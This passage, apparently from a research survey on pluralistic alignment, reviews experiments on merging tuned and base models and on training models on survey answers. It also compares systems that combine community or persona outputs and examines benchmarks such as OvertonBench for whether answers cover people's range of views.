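If tuning makes a model overconfident, averaging its weights with those of the base model might restore some of the lost spread in its answers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested this with the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They varied the tuned model's coefficient λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but ordinary averaging, which follows a straight line, gave similar results.

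They first measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is always 93 per cent sure and is right 40 per cent of the time has a calibration error of 0.53. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, tuning raised the calibration error of all seven Gemma and Qwen models at least fivefold. The table shows the results of merging the two versions of Gemma-3-12B. All columns except calibration error are percentages, where higher is better. The last column is a safety score from ToxiGen, a test of toxic language.

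| Tuned model's coefficient | Exam accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | Hard mathematics | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

The even merge answered more exam questions correctly than either of the models it combined and had half the tuned model's calibration error, but it was much worse than the tuned model at following instructions and at mathematics. Merging with a coefficient of 0.9 kept almost all of the tuned model's skill in both but improved calibration less.

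On SimBench, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. The gain over the tuned model is small, and on this scale the merge's predictions were still about 80 per cent as far from the human answers as a guess that gives every option equal probability. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier do not name the model or the coefficient behind these scores, or say whether they had the merge state percentages or read the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. If it stated percentages, the result shows that merging improved the model's estimates of human opinion, but not necessarily the spread of its own answers.

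The NoveltyBench test comes closer to measuring that spread, because it counts how many different ideas a model produces in response to open-ended questions. For Gemma-3-12B, the tuned model's answers were repetitive, and the base model's were varied but unfocused. Some merges of the two combined variety and usefulness better than either model did. NoveltyBench does not compare how often a model produces each idea with how common that idea is among people.

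Merging a tuned model with its base model makes it much less safe. Tuning had doubled Gemma's ToxiGen score, from 43.2 to 86.4, and a merge with a one-tenth share of the base model lost about two thirds of that gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same share cut the score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that no merge is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. But all nine of their Qwen merges scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. They advise developers to run thorough safety tests before using such a merge.

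### Why these merges can help

The theory of pooling predicts trouble when a merge combines opposed groups, but a base model and its tuned version are not two groups. Treat all of the tuning as one round of training with reward R and penalty β. If merging averages the logits, a merge with coefficient λ on the tuned model is proportional to

π_ref^(1−λ) × [π_ref exp(R/β)]^λ = π_ref exp(λR/β)

The right-hand side is the model that training would have produced with the larger penalty β/λ. Merging with the base model therefore has roughly the same effect as tuning less strongly. In the casino example, where tuning moved the shares to 0.83, 0.05 and 0.11, an even merge brings them back to 0.65, 0.11 and 0.24. This reduces the total variation distance to the town's shares from 0.43 to 0.24.

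A merged model can match the distribution of people's answers better than either source model when one source's probabilities are too close to 0.5 and the other's are too extreme. Suppose 70 per cent of people would say yes to some question, the base model says yes with probability 0.55, and the tuned model says yes with probability 0.95. Averaging their log odds equally gives 0.83, which is closer to 0.70 than either model's probability. A coefficient of 0.24 on the tuned model gives 0.70.

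Here both parent models lean the same way with different strengths, whereas the casino groups lean in opposite directions. Weakening those leanings does not restore the split between the groups. If a developer merged the two groups' models with a third parent that gave all three answers equal probability, and gave that parent half of the total weight, the logarithmic pool would be 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29, with the compromise still the most likely answer.

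Reduced confidence cannot fully explain these merges, because flattening a distribution leaves its most likely answer unchanged, and the merged Gemma chose the correct answer more often than either of the models it was merged from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier suggest that merging moves the weights out of a narrow low-loss region into a broader one, but they offer no formal theory of why merged models outperform both source models. When they instead pushed Gemma-3-12B beyond its tuned weights, doubling the change that tuning had made, exam accuracy fell to 11.6 per cent and the calibration error rose to 0.67.

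### Variety in reasoning

Merging weights saved at different points in a single training run can also restore variety in how a model solves problems. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), small language models were trained on mathematics problems for ten passes over the data. With more training, the models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but beyond a certain point they became less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, because their attempts had become too similar.

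If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. Two models that each average 50 per cent on a pair of problems can therefore differ after repeated attempts. If one has a 0.5 chance on each problem, its chance of solving each at least once in four attempts is 0.94. If the other always solves the first problem and never solves the second, its average stays at 0.50 regardless of the number of attempts.

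Dang and colleagues took an equal average of the final weights and those saved after the first pass. This recovered almost all of the lost success over many attempts and improved the success rate on the first attempt. On a standard set of competition problems, the merged 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did 5 to 7 per cent better when a vote or a reward model picked the final answer from several attempts. Sampling more randomly from the final model did not have the same effect, because the extra variety made individual attempts less accurate.

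They also studied how variety disappears in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, with several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a penalty for diverging from the parent model, training eventually settles on a single good strategy, chosen by chance. With the penalty, the good strategies keep their relative proportions from the parent, so training cannot create variety that the parent lacked. In principle, alignment could preserve a population's split between opinions if the parent matched that split and the reward model scored all the opinions equally, but a reward model trained on people's preferences is unlikely to score them equally.

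A model's answers can be varied without matching those of a population. The two casino groups favour opposite answers, but their distributions are mirror images with identical entropy, so they score the same on a measure of variety. A model that gave all three answers equally often would have more variety than either group and would match neither. The mathematics problems have no population to match. Extra variety is useful there because one attempt may be correct, and the wrong attempts do no harm if something can pick out the right one. By contrast, someone who uses a model to represent public opinion has no reason to discard the unpopular answers.

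Writing experiments show that more varied model output can also fail to cover the range of human responses. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five instruction-tuned models with people on three tasks: inventing uses for objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The study represented each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then counted how many human responses had a model response nearby. As a benchmark, it repeated the count with a second human sample the same size as the model's.

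| Task | Human responses reached by models (%) | Human responses reached by other people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 35 | 89 |
| Unrelated words | 39 | 89 |
| Fan fiction | 47 | 89 |

The models did worst, relative to people, on unusual human responses. Making the sampling more random raised their coverage of uses for objects from 21 to 50 per cent, but the share of their suggestions that resembled any human response fell from 97 to 92 per cent. Even the combined output of several models covered fewer human responses than a single sample of people did. Yang and colleagues tested no base models, so these results show that tuned models are narrow, but not how much of this is due to tuning.

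### Training directly on survey answers

A developer who wants a particular distribution can train for it. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions from American surveys with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Muslims and people earning under $30,000. They fine-tuned base models to match the answer distribution of the group named in the prompt by minimising KL(P‖Q), where P is the group's distribution and Q is the model's. Minimising this across a mixed population leads to the linear pool.

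They tested the models on two sets of questions left out of training. OpinionQA contains about 500 questions from the same polling organisation, the Pew Research Center. The other set has 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances from the groups' answers, so lower is better. The prompted models had no special training and received the best of several prompts for each test.

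| Model | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Guessing that every answer is equally common gives a distance from the human answers of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Resampling the human respondents gives 0.031 and 0.033, which is about the best that any model could do. Training cut the models' distance by 32 to 40 per cent on OpinionQA and by 34 to 42 per cent on the General Social Survey, but the trained models were still about three times as far from the human answers as the resampled respondents were.

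Training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, it closed an average of 43 per cent of the gap between prompting and the human limit for these new groups, compared with 47 per cent for the groups in the training data. The distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096, although the training data included no age groups. The gains were smaller for some new groups, including Orthodox Christians, for whom training closed 30 per cent of the gap.

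These models learned differences between groups as well as moving towards an average American. Suh and colleagues compared each education group's real answers with the model's answers for every other education group. The trained model reproduced the human pattern, in which people with similar levels of education gave similar answers, and the untrained model did not. One set of weights was therefore steerable to groups and gave a realistic spread of answers for each. A user who knew each group's share of the population could combine the model's answers for the groups into a linear pool for the whole population.

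The training target mattered more than the use of survey data itself. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to predict only each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 without this training. When they trained it to predict the full distribution instead, the distance was 0.106. The chat version improved from 0.308 to 0.109, so its earlier tuning had not permanently removed its ability to represent disagreement.

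Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.2, on the answers of the public as a whole to 70 per cent of about 1,500 survey questions. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training. Afterwards, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

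Jo also tried flattening the original model's answer distributions by the same amount on every question, without retraining. This reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, a little over half the improvement that training achieved on new questions. Overconfidence was therefore a large part of the problem, but the model also had to learn which answers people prefer. Merging with a base model mainly addresses the overconfidence.

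Jo trained a separate copy of the model on each of eight topics and tested it on the rest. In nearly every combination, the training brought the model's answers closer to the public's. Training on politics, for example, clearly improved its predictions about trust in institutions. The study did not test new groups. The survey training also made the model less accurate on most of a sample of general-knowledge subjects.

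Matching people was much harder when the model had to write the answer itself. Jo trained another copy on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for instance, something that people read besides books. On new questions, training cut the average total variation distance by only 0.07, to 0.67. That copy also became worse at creative tasks. It broke off about a third of its short stories early and often told jokes without a punchline. A network can learn realistic proportions for a list of options, but there is much less evidence that it can reproduce them in free text, which is how most people use a chatbot.

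### The missing experiment

None of these experiments merges the models of different groups. A brief literature search found no study that trains a model on each group's answers, averages the weights and compares the merged model's answers with those of the combined population. The closest was *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which generates several perspectives within each demographic group and combines the resulting answers without changing the weights.

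The data for such an experiment already exist. A researcher could divide survey respondents by political party, so that each person belongs to exactly one group, and fine-tune a copy of one base model on each group's answer distributions. The researcher could then merge the copies, using the groups' shares as coefficients, to produce a fixed merge with a clear reference population. The merged model would be tested on new questions by reading the option probabilities and by sampling written answers.

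The choice of questions would matter a great deal. Suppose two groups of equal size answer the same question, one splitting 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 across three options and the other 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The linear pool is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the logarithmic pool is 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. The total variation distance between them is about 0.01, far too small to detect when the trained models themselves are imperfect. Many demographic differences are probably of this size, so merging might appear to work well in an experiment that used only ordinary questions. The experiment would need questions on which the groups disagree almost as sharply as the casino groups do, with at least one option in the middle.

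If a merged model matches human answers poorly, the cause could be the original models rather than the merging. Four comparisons, in addition to the one with human answers, would separate the possible causes.

| Compare the merge with | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| A linear pool of the ingredients' answers | Whether merging loses information about the population that the ingredients contain |
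| A logarithmic pool of the ingredients' answers | Whether averaging weights acts like averaging logits |
| One model trained on everyone's answers | Whether a single network could do better with the same data |
| Each ingredient merged with the base model | How much of any improvement comes from reduced confidence |

The last comparison is necessary because averaging several groups' models also weakens each group's changes to the base model. A merged model's answer distribution could therefore move closer to the population's just by becoming flatter, without representing the groups any better. Such flattening may explain the results for merges of tuned and base models.

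The researcher should also try other coefficients, choosing them on one set of questions and testing them on another. Population shares, the obvious choice, may not work best if some ingredients are less accurate than others. When Wu and colleagues combined answers, equal weights worked better overall than weights based on group size, partly because the predictions were less accurate for the groups with larger weights.

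If merging averages logits, the merged model should give too much probability to the middle options on the most divided questions, even when every ingredient model matches its own group perfectly. A merged model that stayed close to the linear pool on those questions would be strong evidence against the pooling argument.

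## Comparisons with systems that combine answers instead of weights

A merge combines the groups' perspectives before the model answers, whereas several other systems keep the perspectives separate and combine what each one produces. Researchers have tested these systems on all three forms of pluralism, so they can be used to judge what merging gives up. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in general terms. Averaging weights produces a model that takes less compute to run, but each original model's contribution is harder to see, and the models can no longer respond to one another's writing.

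### Modular Pluralism

Most of these systems follow a design from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which pairs a large main model with a pool of smaller community models. The standard pool has six models, each a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news or social media. Each community model writes a comment on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways.

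For Overton pluralism, the main model reads all the comments and summarises them in one response. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its response on that. For distributional pluralism, it answers the question once after each comment, and the system averages the answer probabilities:

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the main model's distribution after reading comment i, and wᵢ is the population share of the community that comment represents. This is a linear pool, so it would reproduce the casino town's overall distribution exactly if each dᵢ matched its community's real distribution. However, a single comment may not show how divided its community is.

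The Overton test used situations that each came with a list of relevant values, and a separate model checked how many of these values the response reflected. Coverage rose from 17 to 29 per cent with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the main model and from 19 to 36 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter version, but fell from 17 to 15 per cent with the smallest version. Summarising also loses material. On average, only 51 per cent of the community models' comments were recognisably reflected in the final response, and the main model had added about a third of the sentences itself.

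In one steering test, the model had to decide whether a given value supported an action, opposed it, or could do either. Accuracy rose from 60 to 73 per cent for ChatGPT and from 21 to 52 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Gains were smaller on survey questions, where the model's most likely answer had to match the most common answer in a demographic group. Accuracy there rose from 53 to 56 per cent for ChatGPT and from 45 to 51 per cent for Llama 2. This scoring does not penalise a model for exaggerating a group's majority view.

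The distributional test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from many countries. The average Jensen-Shannon distance from people's answers fell from 0.44 to 0.32 for ChatGPT and from 0.32 to 0.29 for the chat version of Llama 2. With base models as the main model, the distance was lower still, at 0.27 for both families.

### Personas and steered activations in healthcare

Wu and Bodhwani use Modular Pluralism as an example of a system that pursues several forms of pluralism. They stress that each form needs its own evidence, and tests on health questions show why.

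Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replaced the community models with personas. For each question, a language model invents six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. A second model writes a comment as each persona, and the main model applies the same three procedures.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, steer a model's internal activity instead. They assembled 31 values, including benevolence, fairness and karma. For each value, they collected pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on the value, and used the difference in the model's activity to find a direction v. For a new question, a classifier picks the six most relevant values, and the system generates a comment for each by shifting the model's internal state h:

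ĥ = h + sv

The number s sets the strength of the shift. The method needs no fine-tuning, and the main model combines the comments in the three usual ways.

The table averages the scores that Zheng and colleagues report for seven main models on VITAL, a set of health dilemmas and survey questions. Numbers in brackets show how many of the seven plain main models each system beat.

| System | Values covered (%) | Steering accuracy (%) | Jensen-Shannon distance |
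|---|---|---|---|
| Plain main model | 26.9 | 53.7 | 0.335 |
| Modular Pluralism | 20.3 (1) | 45.1 (1) | 0.268 (7) |
| Personas | 29.9 (5) | 47.4 (2) | 0.255 (7) |
| VISPA | 37.0 (7) | 54.4 (3) | 0.228 (7) |

Averaging answer probabilities beat the plain model every time, while summarising or selecting comments often did not. Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the plain model in six of seven cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to its fixed pool of community models, which does not adapt to the question.

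The averaging itself seems to matter. Another method in the same comparison has the main model choose one community model and answer after reading only that model's comment. This method's answers had an average distance of 0.393 from people's answers, worse than the plain model's. Averaging over six comments instead brought the main model closer to the population, though some of that improvement may come from flatter distributions.

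The steering scores are less certain, because the two papers report different results for the persona system on this benchmark even though three researchers worked on both. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, its accuracy is 58 per cent in the first paper and 44 per cent in the second. The higher figure would put it ahead of VISPA, which scored 50 per cent.

The advantage in coverage also looks smaller to human readers. Two of VISPA's authors compared its summaries with the persona system's on 100 dilemmas. They preferred VISPA's 27 times and the persona system's 19 times, and called the rest ties. Adding personas brings diminishing returns. With one 7-billion-parameter main model, coverage was 32 per cent without personas, 38 per cent with one, and 44 per cent with either three or six.

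These systems can come close to survey answers, but their averages do not correspond to a count of real people, because neither a persona nor a value stands for a group of known size.

### Demographic Pluralism

Wu and colleagues tie the average to a population more directly. Their system, Demographic Pluralism, takes a survey question and a country. It always uses age and gender, and a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity also matter for the question. The system then lists every combination of these attributes and estimates each one's share of the population by multiplying the published shares of the separate attributes. It removes impossible or implausible combinations and rescales the remaining shares to sum to one.

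Multiplying the shares is accurate only if the attributes are independent. If half of a town's residents are over 65 and half go to church, multiplying gives a quarter of the town in both groups. But if older residents are more likely to go to church, the true share might be 40 per cent.

For each group, the system generates a typical persona and then several different opinions that such a person might hold. On average, it produces about 32 groups and 88 opinions per question and country. The answering model gives a distribution after reading each opinion, and the final estimate is

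P(y) = Σ wᵢ × (1/mᵢ) Σ Pᵢⱼ(y)

where wᵢ is the weight of group i, mᵢ is its number of opinions and Pᵢⱼ is the distribution after opinion j. The inner average gives one distribution per group, and the outer average pools the groups linearly. The advantage of equal group weights over population shares was never more than 0.008.

The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances, averaged over the countries surveyed, on 1,191 GlobalOpinionQA questions that none of the methods used for training. Each column is a different answering model.

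| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the country | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism beat Modular Pluralism with all four models, without using any survey answers. Results from fine-tuning on survey answers varied widely by model and included both the best and the worst in the table. A second trained method, which learns how much weight to give each of a fixed set of simulated respondents, works only for countries in its training data. Wu and colleagues could compare this method with Demographic Pluralism in 19 countries, where Demographic Pluralism did better with every model.

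They also checked each group separately against the answers of real respondents with matching attributes. With Qwen2.5, the average distance from a group's real answers was 0.267. When the system generated only one opinion per group, that average rose to 0.381, and the distance for whole countries rose from 0.211 to 0.314.

The same problem could affect a linear pool of value models. If preference training had reduced each casino group's model to that group's favourite answer, an equal pool would give the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, a total variation distance of 0.19 from the town's distribution. Pooling preserves disagreement between groups, but it cannot restore disagreement within a group once that group's model has lost it.

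*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) also builds representative personas from government data, but its personas deliberate, and a moderator can combine the results. In three experiments, the researchers used simulated focus groups to write for particular audiences, and members of those audiences preferred the output to an ordinary model's in 75 per cent of trials. This is evidence that the system can produce useful text, but not that it represents views in realistic proportions.

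### Drawing one model for each conversation

A merge family could replace the community models in such a system. At the start of each conversation, the system would pick one group's ingredient model at random, with a probability equal to the group's share of the population, and use it throughout. Because this is a random dictatorship, the answers over many conversations would form the linear pool, and so would match the casino town if each model matched its group. Someone who asked about both the casino and the racecourse in one conversation would get both answers from the same group's model.

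Decision theorists already use this procedure. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) calls it a mixture policy and recommends one draw per episode because switching midway is likely to cause erratic behaviour. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, mention a version for AI models that chooses at random among adapters, one for each person. They prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a lottery. By contrast, a group that expects an average can gain by exaggerating its preferences.

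They also prove that one model can sometimes replace the lottery. In their setting, the model chooses between two options, and each person's preference is a weighted sum of the options' features. Under a mild condition, a single set of parameters gives every person the same expected benefit as the lottery, but it is usually not the average of people's own parameters.

Suppose 70 per cent of residents mildly favour a bus lane, with a preference of 1, and 30 per cent strongly oppose it, with a preference of −4. If a lottery picks one resident to decide, the answer is yes 70 per cent of the time. A single model with log odds of 0.85 for yes gives the same result. The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and a model with those log odds answers yes only 38 per cent of the time. So one fixed model can match the lottery here, but averaging the preferences does not produce that model.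 Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the theory with simple preference models fitted to real choices, not with merged language models.

The example also shows a weakness of the lottery, which ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case the lottery achieves almost none of the benefit of the best compromise, for instance when a small group cares intensely and the majority barely does. But the loss was limited in the four sets of human choices they examined.

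The lottery described so far uses only unmerged models, so it avoids failures like the one in *LEMUR* but gains nothing from merging. Merges could help when some residents hold intermediate views and have no model of their own. Suppose the town is 40 per cent group A, 40 per cent group B and 20 per cent a third group whose answers split 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The whole town's answers then split 0.364, 0.272 and 0.364. A lottery between A's and B's models alone differs from the town's split by 0.082 in total variation. If the system drew the even merge 20 per cent of the time, and the merge behaved like a logarithmic pool, the distance would fall to 0.017.

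For the original two groups, sampling intermediate merges would only add compromise answers that residents do not give. The developer therefore needs to know how many people hold intermediate views. When judgements are not labelled by group, some methods infer hidden types of people and train a model for each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from an election with one winner to one with several.

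A lottery also makes individual conversations unpredictable, so two neighbours could ask the same question and get opposite advice. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a lottery between two policies that on average beats a single compromise policy on both objectives, but warns that this variation may not suit every use. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Sorensen and colleagues, makes a similar point about systems whose behaviour needs tight control.

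### Summarising several merges

To achieve Overton pluralism, the system could generate drafts at several coefficient settings and have a main model summarise them. The merge's bias towards compromise would help, because the drafts could then include a position that neither group's model often takes.

Suppose the system writes six independent drafts about the casino, and the merge again behaves like a logarithmic pool. The chance that the six include all three positions depends on where the drafts come from.

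| Source of the six drafts | Chance that all three positions appear (%) |
|---|---|
| Six from the even merge | 63 |
| Three from each group's model | 70 |
| Two from each group's model and two from the even merge | 85 |

The summary would also have to keep the positions, and Modular Pluralism's summaries left out about half the comments. A single model trained to write multi-view answers might avoid the extra steps.

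Both the lottery and the summary are built from existing parts. None of the systems above contains a merged model, and a brief, incomplete literature search found no test of random draws from merged value models.

### What each approach costs

*Modular Pluralism* estimates that six community models with 7 billion parameters each add 10.4 per cent to the computation of a main model with 405 billion (6 × 7/405 = 0.104). The same formula gives 323 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter main model in its experiments. The formula also omits the main model's extra work, and the distributional procedure runs the main model six times. For steering, the estimate falls to 1.7 per cent, but this assumes that the system chooses a community model before any of them generates a comment, whereas the procedure described in the paper collects all the comments first.

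Demographic Pluralism needs no community models, but it requires many more passes. It took about as long as Modular Pluralism on GlobalOpinionQA and about three times as long on the health questions. Wu and colleagues found that keeping only the five opinions with the largest weights preserved much of the advantage, though they did not measure the time this would save.

| Approach | Models stored | Work per answer | Population shares | To add a group later |
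|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | Main model and one per community | Six comments, then one to six runs of the main model | For distributional answers only | Train one community model |
| Demographic Pluralism | One or two | About 88 opinions and 88 answers | Estimated from public statistics | Add its attributes to the list |
| VISPA | One or two, plus 31 directions | Six comments, then one to six runs of the main model | None, since values are not groups | Find a new direction |
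| One random draw per conversation | One per group | One run | Required | Train one ingredient and change the odds |
| Summary of several merges | One per group and a main model | One run per draft, then a summary | Not required | Train one ingredient |
| Fixed merge | One | One run | Optional, as coefficients | Train one ingredient and merge again |

Adding a group is easiest when the perspectives stay separate. *Modular Pluralism* tested this by adding a model trained on Asian or African cultural texts to its six Western ones. The distance from survey answers fell by 5.2 per cent for the Asian countries tested and 6.7 per cent for the African ones, while results for other countries stayed about as good. A fixed merge does not keep the perspectives separate. If a third group joins the casino town's merge on equal terms, each original group's coefficient falls from a half to a third on every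 question, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

Population shares may be hard to find, especially for groups that share values rather than demographic traits. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out which shares are consistent with people's pairwise judgements, then train one model to represent the groups in proportion. This would help a developer who has the judgements but doesn't know each group's share of the population.

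### The case for a fixed merge

A fixed merge takes much less compute to run than a system that writes and combines many comments. Its advantage over the lottery is smaller, since the lottery also runs only one model per answer. If the ingredients are adapters on a common parent, storing them all takes little space. But *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) points out that a service with many adapters has to select, load and cache the right one for each request, which a single merged model avoids. A fixed merge is also simpler to distribute, because anyone who can run the parent can run the merge.

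A fixed merge can be cheaper, but the stronger argument for it is that it can give better answers when values conflict only in part, because one response can then serve them all. If a system chose at random, with equal odds, between the unfiltered helpfulness and harmlessness models of Xu and colleagues, its average scores would be 0.376 for helpfulness and −0.720 for harmlessness, because the user would sometimes get a harmful answer and sometimes an unhelpful one. The merge of the same two models scored higher on both, at 1.624 and −0.010.

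## Tests of whether one answer covers the range of views

A merged model may please two groups with one response by leaving out what each group most wants to say. Rewards and answer frequencies cannot reveal this omission. Testing for Overton pluralism means checking whether a single answer contains all the reasonable views on a question. In the largest test with human raters, models released by early 2025 covered well under half of those views.

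### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani describe success at Overton pluralism with two fractions. Let O_H be the set of views that people support and O_M the set of views in the model's answer. Then

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Coverage is the share of supported views that the answer contains. Validity is the share of the answer's views that people support. Three answers to the casino question score as follows.

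| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the casino with limits | 1/3 | 1 |
| All three views | 1 | 1 |
| All three views, and a proposal to make gambling compulsory | 1 | 3/4 |

Both scores are needed because a bad answer can be perfect on one of them. The compromise has perfect validity because some residents do want limits, and the answer with the absurd proposal has perfect coverage.

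Both scores depend on how finely the tester divides opinion. If the tester splits "allow with limits" into shorter opening hours, a cap on bets and a ban on advertising, the town has five views instead of three. The coverage of an answer that discusses all three limits, but neither full permission nor refusal, then rises from 1/3 to 3/5. Wu and Bodhwani also advise testers to remove paraphrases, so that a model cannot seem more pluralistic by repeating itself.

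### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, they recruited 1,208 people representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 15 political questions and 45 about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft.

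Each participant received three questions at random. For each one, they wrote their own view and rated eight models' answers from 1 (their view is not represented at all) to 5 (fully represented). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm groups people who voted alike, choosing the number of groups that separates them most cleanly, and each group counts as one view. On average, it found 9.6 groups for a political question and 7.1 for the others. People approved of 85 per cent of the statements by members of their own group and 49 per cent of the rest, so the groups differ but overlap. An answer covers a group's view if the group rates the answer at least 4 on average, and a model's score is its average coverage over all the questions.

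Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 0.39. Most differences between models were too small to be reliable. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score is still only 0.69.

Some of these views belong to very few people. Each question had about 60 participants, and one about firing government workers produced 19 groups, so some groups may have had only one or two members. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a score that weights each group by its size. In the casino town, an answer that states only the compromise and an answer that states only "allow" would both score 0.33 without weights. With weights, the first would score 0.19 and the second 0.405.

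The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score. A model that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, with 0.53. The scores may be low partly because people who share a view do not always agree on whether an answer represents it.

Results also varied by subject. Of the models tested, DeepSeek V3 scored highest on everyday values (0.49) and lowest on politics (0.22). OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on politics (0.36) but below average on everyday values. A merged model that does well on one kind of question may therefore do badly on another.

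Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict them. They gave it each participant's written view and ratings of other models' answers. Based on the predicted ratings, three newer models scored 0.35 (Grok-4), 0.33 (GPT-5.1) and 0.19 (Gemini 3 Pro) on the political questions.

The reported rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores overstates how well the automated judge agrees with people. The calculation replaced one model's human ratings at a time with predicted scores and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of the ranking matched automatically. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranks first and people rank seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. The judge may help screen out weak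 models, but a close comparison between a merged model and the models it combines would need human raters.

### Neutral answers and answers in the middle

In an earlier study, people had rated the political slant of seven of the eight models on the same 15 political questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models rated as more neutral tended to have somewhat lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

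Their explanation is still plausible. A model that gives one centrist answer can look neutral even though it leaves out other views, and a model that presents several views may seem biased to some readers.

A merge of opposed groups is especially likely to give the centrist answer if it behaves like a logarithmic pool, which favours compromise. Both casino groups might see "allow with limits" as fair to the other side, so the merge could pass a test of political slant. But its answer would state a view that only 19 per cent of residents hold. People who want the casino without limits might feel partly represented and rate the answer 3, which is below OvertonBench's threshold. A developer who wants Overton pluralism therefore has to measure coverage directly.

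High coverage has drawbacks too. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that OvertonBench's score always improves when an answer includes more views, even though adding one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and long answers are harder to read. The formula does reward added views, but the score depends on how people rate the answers, and a group's rating could drop if its view gets less space. The objection is stronger for tests in which a program checks the answer against a list.

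### Opinions from online discussions

OvertonBench uses people's views on questions that researchers chose. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses opinions that people volunteered in about 1,200 Reddit discussions. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single points and groups the points that express the same opinion. A language model then judges which of these opinions a response contains.

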